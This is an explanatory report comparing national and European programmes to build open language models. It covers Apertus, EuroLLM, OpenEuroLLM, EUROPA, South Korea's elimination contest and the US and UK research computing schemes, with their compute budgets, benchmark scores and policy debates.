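In June 2026, the team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models meant to demonstrate ways of shrinking a large one. Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July. According to its model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team continued pretraining the original models, using another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger. By the compute formula, the larger model's extra training took about an eighth as many operations as the original run. The new version accepts images and audio, can work through a problem before answering, and handles up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. In the model card, the developers rate its performance as comparable to that of other models of similar size. Swissinfo considers Apertus to be closing the gap with its rivals but still weak on important tasks.

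By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, according to Swissinfo. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, knew of at least 70 organisations or projects running it and more than a hundred adapted versions. The 70 deployments are probably a better guide to use than the downloads, because one user may download a model many times. Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, mostly for its migration office. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted it, along with other models, for Southeast Asian languages. Businesses can use it through Swisscom, a strategic partner of the project, and a few other hosts, and Public AI offers it to the general public.

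EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes Apertus as a base for other organisations to build on. In it, Schlag says, "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) plan regular updates over the coming years, with Apertus 2.0 due in 2027.

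## European multilingual model consortia

The Apertus team had more than half of a national supercomputer to itself. Researchers in the EU who want computing time on that scale usually apply to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers with its member countries and allots time on them. Three groups have set out to train an open model for all 24 official EU languages on these machines. EuroLLM, a small group of universities and companies, released its largest model in December 2025. OpenEuroLLM, which has 20 partners and an EU grant, is due to end in January 2028. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won a computing prize in June 2026 and plans a far larger model than the other two have released.

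### EuroLLM

The EuroLLM developers released models with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters before the 22-billion-parameter model. Their technical report on the largest, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), lists 13 institutions, including Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, CentraleSupélec near Paris, the University of Edinburgh, and the translation companies Acolad and TransPerfect. An EU research programme, the European Research Council and Portugal's recovery plan each funded part of the work, and three EuroHPC grants provided the computing time.

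The team trained the model on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona with Nvidia H100 chips. The compute formula gives 5.4 × 10^23 operations for 22.6 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens. That is 1.4 times BLOOM's total and about a twelfth of Apertus 70B's. The run probably took between 400,000 and 1 million GPU-hours, depending on how efficiently the team used the chips.

The model covers the official EU languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Chinese, Catalan and Ukrainian. Most of the text came from existing web collections. One collection held enough text in German, Spanish, French and Italian, but for the other languages the team merged four collections and removed the duplicates. A small classifier then scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team sorted the pages into three tiers and saved the best tier for the end of training. It also added millions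 of sentences paired with their translations, from sources such as European Parliament proceedings and EU legislation.

Some of the training material came from Chinese and American models. The team used Alibaba's Qwen to write about 1.7 million mathematics exercises. To teach the model to follow instructions, the team assembled 10.6 million examples, many with answers from DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. Of these examples, 60% were in English, only 20% were in other languages, and the rest were code, mathematics and science.

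The scores below come from the technical report. MMMLU and MGSM are multilingual versions of the MMLU knowledge exam and the GSM8K mathematics problems, and WMT24++ is a translation test on which software estimates the quality of each translation. The scores on these three tests cover only EU languages. On the other tests, three AI models judged whether each answer matched the correct one, so the figures for Apertus differ slightly from those in its own report.

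| Model | MMLU (English) | MMMLU | MGSM | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EuroLLM 22B** | 69.8 | 65.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| **EuroLLM 9B** | 65.5 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 83.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.9 | 61.7 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 80.1 | 68.2 | 88.8 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 77.3 | 76.0 | 90.8 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.4 | 75.8 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.0 | 79.9 | 92.0 | 81.8 |

The developers call EuroLLM the strongest fully open European model. It beat Apertus 70B on all four of these tests with a third of the parameters, although Apertus did better on another translation test. The lead seems to come from instruction tuning, because Apertus was ahead when the team compared the two models before that stage. The American OLMo 3.1, also fully open, did better than EuroLLM on knowledge and mathematics, even in EU languages.

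In translation, EuroLLM competes with the best open-weight models of its size. It almost matched Google's Gemma and beat Qwen and Mistral. The 9-billion-parameter version translated nearly as well as the 22-billion one, so the extra parameters helped mainly with knowledge and reasoning.

The group's next step is to build models that also handle speech, images and video. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*, EuroHPC has granted the group 2 million GPU-hours for this work on JUPITER, a newer and larger machine in Germany.

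### OpenEuroLLM

Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates OpenEuroLLM. Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The partners come from nine countries and include universities, companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn, and five supercomputing centres. Work began in February 2025. The partners plan to publish everything, including the training data, and let others turn the models into products.

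Published budgets range from about €20 million to €80 million because they count different things. The EU's grant is €20.65 million (Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, *OpenEuroLLM*). Partners and national agencies pay the rest of the €37.4 million total reported at the launch (Meyer, 2025, *AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*). Later figures of €35 million and 860 million Czech crowns look like rounded versions of that total.

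Two higher figures are harder to explain. Peter Sarlin of Silo AI told TNW (2025) that the project had €52 million, and heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* gives €54 million, based on the tender documents. The most likely explanation is that both include related work, since the €37.4 million covers only building the models, according to Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe's digital sovereignty roadmap*. The €80 million comes from slides that Hajič presented at a meeting in Poznań (*OpenEuroLLM*, 2025). It covers OpenEuroLLM, its sister project LLMs4EU (which adapts models for particular uses), and a third project that coordinates them.

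These sums exclude computing time, which Sarlin thought might be worth more than the cash. The project's grants so far come to about 14.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $22 million to $44 million at the rental prices used earlier. The value is probably towards the lower end, because many of those hours are on older chips.

The number of target languages has also varied. It was 32 according to Meyer, "37+" in Hajič's slides, and 42 in an April 2026 interview with him, iDNES.cz's *Češi staví evropskou AI. Brusel ji pak ale možná zakáže vlastní regulací*. The core is the EU's 24 official languages and those of countries negotiating to join. Hajič also named Georgian and Armenian in Aktuálně.cz's *Evropané vytváří novou AI. V čem bude lepší než americká a čínská?*, and the original plan included Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

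OpenEuroLLM started with computing time left over from earlier projects. In May 2025, it won 1.5 million GPU-hours on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland through a Finnish call for proposals (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). It also received 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo in Italy, to use between May and November. That December, EuroHPC granted it over 10 million more across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. It was the first AI project to get this kind of "strategic" access to several EuroHPC centres. The project planned to use the hours mainly to prepare for its flagship models, with small experiments guiding the design.

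Even after the grant, Hajič said in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps*, published in March 2026, that "securing more compute for creating the final models" remained a significant challenge. OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU-hours exceed the roughly 6 million that Apertus needed for its main run, but they are split across four machines. A training run normally has to stay on one machine because its GPUs constantly exchange results over a fast internal network. Experiments also use a large share of the hours. Hajič told iDNES.cz in April that only the German centre could train the largest models, and that it had been out of action for half a year. The project was several months late, and he expected to need an extension beyond January 2028.

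OpenEuroLLM produced mostly research tools in its first year. It trained a series of models with 2 billion parameters, some on 100 billion tokens in various languages so that researchers could compare them, and others on 4 trillion tokens to find the best mix of languages. With outside groups, it also built MixtureVitae, a collection of text under permissive licences. The project reports that models trained on MixtureVitae do as well as or better than those trained on leading collections whose rights are less clear.

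OpenEuroLLM's first larger model is Prelude, with 9 billion parameters. The project's schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, set a date of 31 July 2026 for the first models. Prelude was still in training that month, though intermediate versions were already public. The finished model has since been released, along with its training data and code, under a licence that allows commercial use, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*.

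Prelude was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the formula comes to 5.5 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the same as EuroLLM 22B. Training ran on 1,024 of Leonardo's Nvidia A100 chips. If they worked as fast as BLOOM's A100s did, the run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or two months. Prelude is a base model without instruction tuning or safety training. OpenEuroLLM warned against using it as a chatbot and promised a tuned version within weeks.

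According to OpenEuroLLM, about 80% of Prelude's training text is English, code or mathematics, and the project's other languages share the remaining 20%. This split fits poorly with Hajič's aim of roughly equal quality in every European language, and OpenEuroLLM says Prelude performs best in languages with plenty of text. The multilingual share is still about 2 trillion tokens, more than five times as much text as BLOOM was trained on across all its languages.

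### EUROPA and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 to award computing time for building one very large model. Entrants had to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters and release its weights. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), a company had to lead each bid, and the bidders had to be under EU control. They also had to show that they had already built models with more than 100 billion parameters, which ruled out most university groups.

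On 19 June, the European Commission announced that the EUROPA consortium had won (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, leads the consortium. Its earlier models include Colosseum, with 355 billion parameters, and Domyn-Large, with 263 billion (heise online, *400 Billion Parameter Model*). Neither the Commission nor Domyn named the consortium's other members when they announced the award.

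The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC JU (2026) gives no figure in GPU-hours, so any conversion is rough. If EuroHPC's machines have 50,000 GPUs in total, which is about the right order of magnitude but not an official count, 2.5% is 1,250 GPUs, or about 11 million GPU-hours over a year. That is close to OpenEuroLLM's December grant. A commentary by aicentral in *Sovereign Compute* calls the prize the EU's largest-ever compute allocation, but Domyn (2026) calls it "one of the largest".

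Whether 11 million GPU-hours is enough depends mainly on the model's design. If a 400-billion-parameter model used every parameter on every token, training it on 15 trillion tokens, the number used for Apertus, would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 25 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. A mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its parameters on each token would need only 2.5 million GPU-hours, and the competition's organisers pointed entrants towards this design.

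The estimate seems reasonable compared with two existing models. Training South Korea's 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 took 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours. The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 for two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Newstream's *Evropská AI se dere vzhůru. Mistral novým modelem dotahuje čínskou špičku*. That is about 5.8 million GPU-hours on chips faster than the H100s in MareNostrum 5.

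The prize should therefore cover the final run of a mixture-of-experts model, but trial runs could be harder to fit in. At the ratios Denain and Wu found in three companies, a project with a final run of 2.5 million GPU-hours would use 11 to 26 million in total. Domyn may need fewer experiments because it has trained large models before.

The Commission expects the model to "perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities", which looks unlikely. A single training run using all 11 million of EUROPA's hours would have about a thirtieth of the compute used for Grok 4, a 2025 model. A model with 400 billion parameters is also no longer especially large. CzechCrunch's *Nejambicióznější AI model Evropy se jmenuje podle tlusté kočky* gives 1.6 trillion for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also an open-weight model. EUROPA has a better chance of leading in the EU's smaller languages.

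Domyn is also building a supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. This is separate from the EuroHPC prize, and Domyn has not said that EUROPA will use it. The company describes the machine as one of the largest "in Regulated Industries", which reveals little about its size because the biggest AI clusters belong to technology companies. If EUROPA did get time on it, the project could use the extra GPUs for the trial runs, but part of an effort to make Europe more independent would then run on a machine built with a Gulf state.

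### Working across several machines

These projects have to apply for computing time at each stage. A EuroHPC grant covers a particular machine for a set period, which may be as short as two months, and a team must have its data and software ready when the period starts. Sources may report the same grant in different units. EuroHPC gave EuroLingua-GPT, a German and Swedish project, 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT*. Each node there has four GPUs, so idw, a German science news service, reported the grant as 8.8 million GPU-hours.

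LUMI has AMD chips, while Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 have two different generations of Nvidia chips, so training software that runs well on one supercomputer usually needs work before it runs well on another. OpenEuroLLM spent part of its first year building software that could train and test models on several of these machines, partly to avoid depending on a single centre. It also put shared copies of its datasets on all three, so that teams would not each have to download and store their own.

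Prelude shows the benefit of this preparation. The project trained it on Leonardo's Nvidia chips, and a developer then began instruction tuning on LUMI's AMD chips, according to birgermoell's *OELLM 9B 256K SFT*. Moving smaller jobs between machines works well. But Hajič said that only the German centre could handle the largest model, and portable software is little help if its machine breaks down.

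Staff are also spread out. EuroLLM relied on a few people working closely across borders. According to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*, two French doctoral students with posts at companies worked with the team in Lisbon. OpenEuroLLM has far more institutions to coordinate, and Hajič credited its first-year results "especially" to the core partners, which suggests that partners contributed unevenly. Partners can also change owners. Aicentral reports that the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha in April 2026.

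### One large project or many small ones

When OpenEuroLLM began, Sarlin told TNW that Europe needed one focused effort "rather than having many small, fragmented projects". The number of projects has grown since then. The table lists some of the computing grants for European-language models, but not EUROPA's prize or the grants for EuroLLM 22B.

| Project | GPU-hours | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLingua-GPT | 8.8 million | May 2024 to April 2025 |
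| Tilde's model for 34 languages | 2 million | one year |
| OpenEuroLLM, first grants | 4.5 million | from May 2025 |
| Model with a focus on Italian | 1.2 million | two months from October 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM, strategic access | over 10 million | from December 2025 |
| EuroLLM, next models | 2 million | from 2026 |

These grants total more than 28 million GPU-hours, over four times what Apertus used for its main training run. They covered different chips at different times, so nobody could have combined them all. But two or three of them on the same machine would have been enough to train a much larger model than any of the projects has released.

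The overlap also extends to people and governments. Heise online reported in 2025 that many of OpenEuroLLM's partners had also belonged to OpenGPT-X, a German-led project that had just released a model for the 24 official EU languages. Portugal launched its Amalia model in July 2026 with €5.5 million of EU recovery money and time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, according to CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push*. Slator reported that the European Commission's translation department released a model for all 24 languages the same month, adapted from one of Mistral's open models. Less than a month earlier, the Commission had chosen EUROPA to train a new model.

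Defenders of the smaller projects argue that these projects build skills and produce material others can use. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says that expertise and infrastructure matter even more than the model itself. Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh, a EuroLLM researcher, argues that a 22-billion-parameter model is small enough for universities to run and study. The scores support using a model of that size for translation, where a larger one would have added little, but less so for general knowledge.

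There is fairly good evidence that these projects share data. EuroLLM and Prelude were both trained on web text from HPLT, an earlier EU-funded project. The EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM projects also worked together on a synthetic dataset for languages with little text. Because of this reuse, some of a small project's work remains useful even if few people use its model.

Separate teams can also try different mixes of training data. Prelude's developers trained it mostly on English, code and mathematics. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde alternated between equal amounts of each language and the amounts found on the web. Nobody yet knows which approach suits Europe's smaller languages best, and a single project would probably have tested only one of them at full scale.

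However, openness about training data carries legal risk. Hajič wants users to be able to trace a model back to its training data, but that data comes largely from the web. He told iDNES.cz that he feared spending €35 million on a great model, only for a change in copyright rules to make it unusable. Companies that keep their data secret face the same rules, but outsiders would find it harder to show a violation.

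Relying on one project has its own risks. Aicentral points out that the Grand Challenge had a single winner and that the Commission has no fallback if EUROPA fails. Mistral, a private company, may supply one. In October 2026 it presented Mistral Large 4, which it trained in its own European data centres and which works in all the official EU languages. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Anyone with enough GPUs could then run a European model two and a half times the minimum size the Commission set for EUROPA, though Mistral, unlike OpenEuroLLM, would not publish its training data.

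## South Korea's national model competition

South Korea pays several companies to build national models and makes them compete for the money. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five company-led teams. It planned to evaluate them every six months and drop one each time until two remained. By early December 2026, it had held two evaluations and three teams were left. The ministry expects to choose the final two in February 2027.

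### Money, chips and scoring

Fifteen teams applied, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. The government chose five, led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI (from a video-game group), the start-up Upstage and Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs the country's main search portal. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put the government's support at a total of 200 billion won, about $150 million. According to Inven Global, each team got 2.8 billion won for data, and all five shared another 30 billion won of purchased text and broadcast video. The ministry also offered help with hiring, but only Upstage asked for it.

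The government rented its first GPUs from two contestants. SK Telecom supplied 1,024 Nvidia B200 chips for Upstage and LG, and Naver supplied 1,024 older H200 chips for NC AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *"주사위는 던져졌다"…국대 AI 첫 탈락자, 1차 발표회서 판가름?* As part of the arrangement, neither company received GPUs for its own model in 2025.

In 2026, the ministry gave each team 768 B200 chips for the first half of the year and planned to give each about 1,000 for the second. It priced the second batch at 40 billion won a team, or 120 billion won for three teams. At the same price per chip, the first batch, shared by four teams, would have cost about as much, so GPU support in 2026 alone probably exceeded the 200 billion won announced at the start. A team that ran all its chips continuously through the year would have used about 7.8 million GPU-hours, somewhat more than the main Apertus run.

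The ministry set each team a target of at least 95% of the performance of the best foreign models released in the previous six months, so the target rises as those models improve. In both rounds so far, teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of outside experts and 25 for the opinions of users.

### The "from scratch" dispute

The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025. SK Telecom's A.X K1 had 519 billion parameters, LG's K-EXAONE had 236 billion and Upstage's Solar Open had 100 billion. Upstage trained its model in about two months on 504 chips, using roughly 0.7 million GPU-hours.

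On 15 January 2026, the ministry dropped two teams, Naver and NC AI, instead of one. LG came first. The ministry judged that Naver had not developed enough of its model itself. It did not publish NC AI's scores.

The project required teams to build their models "from scratch". ZDNet Korea defined this as doing everything oneself, including collecting the data and designing, training and tuning the model. The ministry's minimum condition was less strict, allowing a team to use a published design if it reset the weights and trained them itself. LG had done this with K-EXAONE, enlarging the design of one of its earlier models about sevenfold and restarting training from nothing.

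Naver's model handled images as well as text. Its image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the language model can use, had weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) attributes Naver's elimination to those weights. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports a broader reason, that Naver had fine-tuned foreign models. Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and that the language model was its own.

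Upstage had faced a more serious accusation at the start of January, when the head of another start-up claimed that Solar Open was derived from a Chinese model. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised.

The ministry had a reasonable case against Naver. It was paying teams to learn how to train every part of a model, and outsiders can't fully check what data a borrowed encoder was trained on. But the borrowed weights would keep working whatever Alibaba did. The rule also came late, since the ministry and the teams agreed on the evaluation criteria only in mid-December, when the models were nearly finished. A rule about weights also doesn't cover training text written by foreign models, which EuroLLM used in large amounts.

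The ministry then invited applications for a fourth place. Naver and NC AI declined, as did Kakao, which had failed to make the original five. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw limited returns for the risk (*Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Two start-ups, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, applied, and the ministry chose Motif. It gave Motif the same number of chips as the other teams and a development period from February to July.

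### The second round

For the second round, the ministry based 25 of the 40 benchmark points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines several difficult tests into a score out of 100. The other 15 points came from a Korean state agency's tests in subjects such as mathematics, safety and the Korean language. Ten experts judged each team's technology and plans. The user panels consisted of 49 professionals, such as heads of AI start-ups, and 185 members of the public.

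On 18 August, the ministry announced that it had dropped Motif, whose model had the highest index score of the four. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry published them on 27 August, after the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists the points, and *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) lists the index scores.

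| Team and model | Index score | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The scores suggest that the user panels decided the result, although Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that no single category had. Without the panels, Motif would have finished second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated. The panels may well have judged fairly, since a model can do well on difficult tests and still be awkward to use. But users also respond to the interface and the tools around a model. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes an executive who wanted the ministry to record exactly which version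 and system the panels had tried.

The way the ministry converted index scores into points also hurt Motif. Each team received about a quarter of its index score, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points. Even the best model in the world, which scored 63, would have received only about 16 of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the full 25 points for matching that model, Motif would still have finished last, but less than a point behind LG.

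Some people also suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, came to the government from LG AI Research. There's no evidence that his background affected either round, but it is a good reason to publish full scores from the start.

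### Whether the method worked

The competition produced large models quickly. LG's models grew from 236 billion parameters to 750 billion in about eight months. OpenEuroLLM, which also began work in 2025, released its first 9-billion-parameter model in 2026. Part of the difference is that LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Naver had all built language models before the competition.

The best Korean model moved closer to the frontier between January and August, but Motif, the team that built the August model, was eliminated. 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the best Korean model scored 32 on the index in January, against 51 for the best foreign one (63%), and 47 against 63 in August (75%). The best of the remaining teams reached 59% of the leader's score, below the January figure. Whether a team meets the 95% target also depends heavily on which models and tests it is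 compared with. LG claimed in December 2025 to have reached 104% of the average of a set of global models on 13 benchmarks.

A fixed calendar also encourages teams to work on whatever the next evaluation will measure. LG, which had the lowest benchmark score in August, released K-EXAONE 2.5 in November. According to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026), the model's score on an office automation test had risen from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks, and it supported two languages, down from ten. LG ran the tests itself and published no Korean-language scores. The model may be much better for many users, but it isn't clear that a national project should produce a narrower one.

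NC AI, one of the dropped teams, said it would concentrate on AI for particular industries. Motif said after its elimination that it could not have built its model without the programme, which suggests that the public money spent on it was useful. The ministry offered Motif no special support afterwards, though the company can apply to other government schemes. Ahn Kwang-seob, a professor at Sejong University, argues that what happens to the dropped teams over the next six months will show whether the ministry really wants to develop the whole industry.

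Bae partly conceded the point in September, saying that the government had designed the eliminations when it was short of GPUs and should now ask how to develop more contenders (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). He also acknowledged that many Korean organisations still use Chinese open-weight models.

Companies and experts consulted by the ministry, however, agreed that catching up with the frontier requires concentrating resources, and Ryu said that about 1,000 GPUs a team was too few, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The government therefore plans a separate 4.7 trillion won programme, with more than twenty times the original budget. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match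 the state's money. Ryu called competing with the richest American companies unrealistic and aims to rival the best Chinese models. The programme is due to start in March 2027, and it is not yet clear how much preference the two finalists will get.

It is not obvious whether concentrating resources or spreading them works better. The EU's Grand Challenge picked a single winner at the outset, while India spreads its support more widely. By September 2025, its IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing time, had chosen about a dozen teams and had no schedule for eliminating them. One of them, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In February 2026, Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch for Indian languages, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and later released the weights. The larger one is about a seventh the size of K-EXAONE 2.0.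 India avoided dropping a team as strong as Motif, but none of its teams had produced a model on the Korean scale by then.

### What the companies give back

The companies' clearest contribution is open weights. The ministry gave credit for open-source plans when it chose the teams, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Anyone can download A.X K1 and K-EXAONE 2.0, but few organisations have the GPUs to run a model with 750 billion parameters. LG partly solved this in November by offering free online access to K-EXAONE 2.5, although a similar offer in January was temporary.

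The government also wants a service for the general public. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch "AI for all" on 15 December 2026, with general chatbots and assistants that connect to government systems, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). KT and Kakao both failed to make the competition's original five. Each company's own Korean-trained models must account for at least half of the service's model use, and other Korean companies' models for at least 30%. Foreign models can therefore account for at most 20%, which the state does not fund.

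Bae told the cabinet that the project had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, and that users would get the equivalent of a premium subscription free, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). The claim is hard to check because the government has not published which services it compared or how. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* lists independent scores from a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which the main Korean models score 8 to 14 and the leader scores 66. These scores are not comparable with the August ones, and they measure models without the search tools and government data that the services may add. A service could do well on everyday questions with a much weaker model, but 90% of a premium service's overall performance seems unlikely.

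The existing programme gives companies GPUs and data without taking equity in them. The new frontier programme would take equity, so the public could share in any profits as well as use the models.

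## Research computing in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain mostly grant researchers computing time and let them choose which models to build, whereas South Korea's science ministry tells its teams what to build and drops the ones that fall behind. The American and British grants usually include no money, so the researchers' employers still pay their salaries.

### The American plan

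In 2020, Congress asked for a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computers, data and software for researchers outside the big technology companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and the White House science office appointed 12 experts, the NAIRR Task Force, to write it. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and software, with $750 million invested every two years to keep the equipment up to date. Coordinating the programme would cost another $55–65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million.

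The body running NAIRR would own few machines. Supercomputing centres and cloud companies would supply the rest, and users would reach them all through one website. Most of the capacity would serve many small projects, but the task force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

Larger requests would face more scrutiny. Staff would check a short form for requests of about $1,000 and reply within two weeks. That amount buys roughly 330 to 670 GPU-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each, enough for one class of students for a semester. Expert panels would judge bigger requests every quarter, and federal agencies could hand out credits alongside their own research grants.

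### The pilot and the operations centre

NSF started a pilot in January 2024 without the task force's $750 million for new equipment. It combined time on existing federal machines with contributions from companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NSF's 2026 report on the pilot, *NAIRR at 2 years*, counts 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors but gives no dollar value for the companies' contributions, so their share of the total is unclear. When the pilot began, Nvidia valued its contribution at $30 million and Microsoft valued its own at $20 million. These contributions were mostly cloud credits, which cost a company less to provide than their list price.

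In its first two years, the pilot supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with users in every state. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 projects. These figures don't measure how much computing each recipient got. NAIRR now takes applications in monthly rounds, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by Granted, a company that sells tools to grant applicants.

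The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF had invited bids for a permanent operator, but full proposals were not due until February 2026. On 1 September, it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will build the website, train users and coordinate the companies and agencies that supply machines.

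Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's AI infrastructure, but this is true only of its coordination. The award cannot pay for research or equipment, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call. The award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force estimated coordination would cost. NAIRR still depends on agencies and companies choosing to offer computers.

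The task force wanted Congress to establish NAIRR in law and fund it before anything else. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to do this. It lapsed when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. NSF can run NAIRR without such a law, but the programme then competes with everything else in the agency's budget. A law would make NAIRR harder to close, although Congress would still have to approve its funding each year.

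### The Genesis Mission and OLMo

The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, leads a separate programme, the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform and choose at least 20 scientific problems to work on. NAIRR's users choose their own problems. Bruch reports that the San Diego centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, sees the two programmes as aligned because NAIRR gives the wider research community access to computing and data.

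NSF has also funded open language models directly. In August 2025, it announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and Nvidia added $77 million. The money is for open models that scientists can adapt and study. NSF's share alone is more than twice its award for the NAIRR operations centre.

The institute's OLMo 3 models, released in November 2025, have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Anyone can use them commercially, and the institute also publishes the training data, the code and intermediate versions of each model. A later version, OLMo 3.1, beat the European fully open models on knowledge and mathematics in the EuroLLM developers' tests but trailed Alibaba's Qwen3.

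The NSF award can't have contributed much to that result, since OLMo 3 came out three months after it and the institute had been building OLMo models for years. Unlike a grant of GPU-hours, the award gives an experienced team money for staff as well as computing.

### Britain's machines and the 2030 target

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of two sites funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The larger machine, Isambard-AI, opened on 17 July 2025 and cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the type used to train Apertus. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* puts its running costs at a further £75 million over five years.

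The government confirmed the funding in late 2023, and the machine was fully working less than two years later. Comparable supercomputers usually take three to five years, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The Bristol team saved time by installing the machine in prefabricated units that look like shipping containers.

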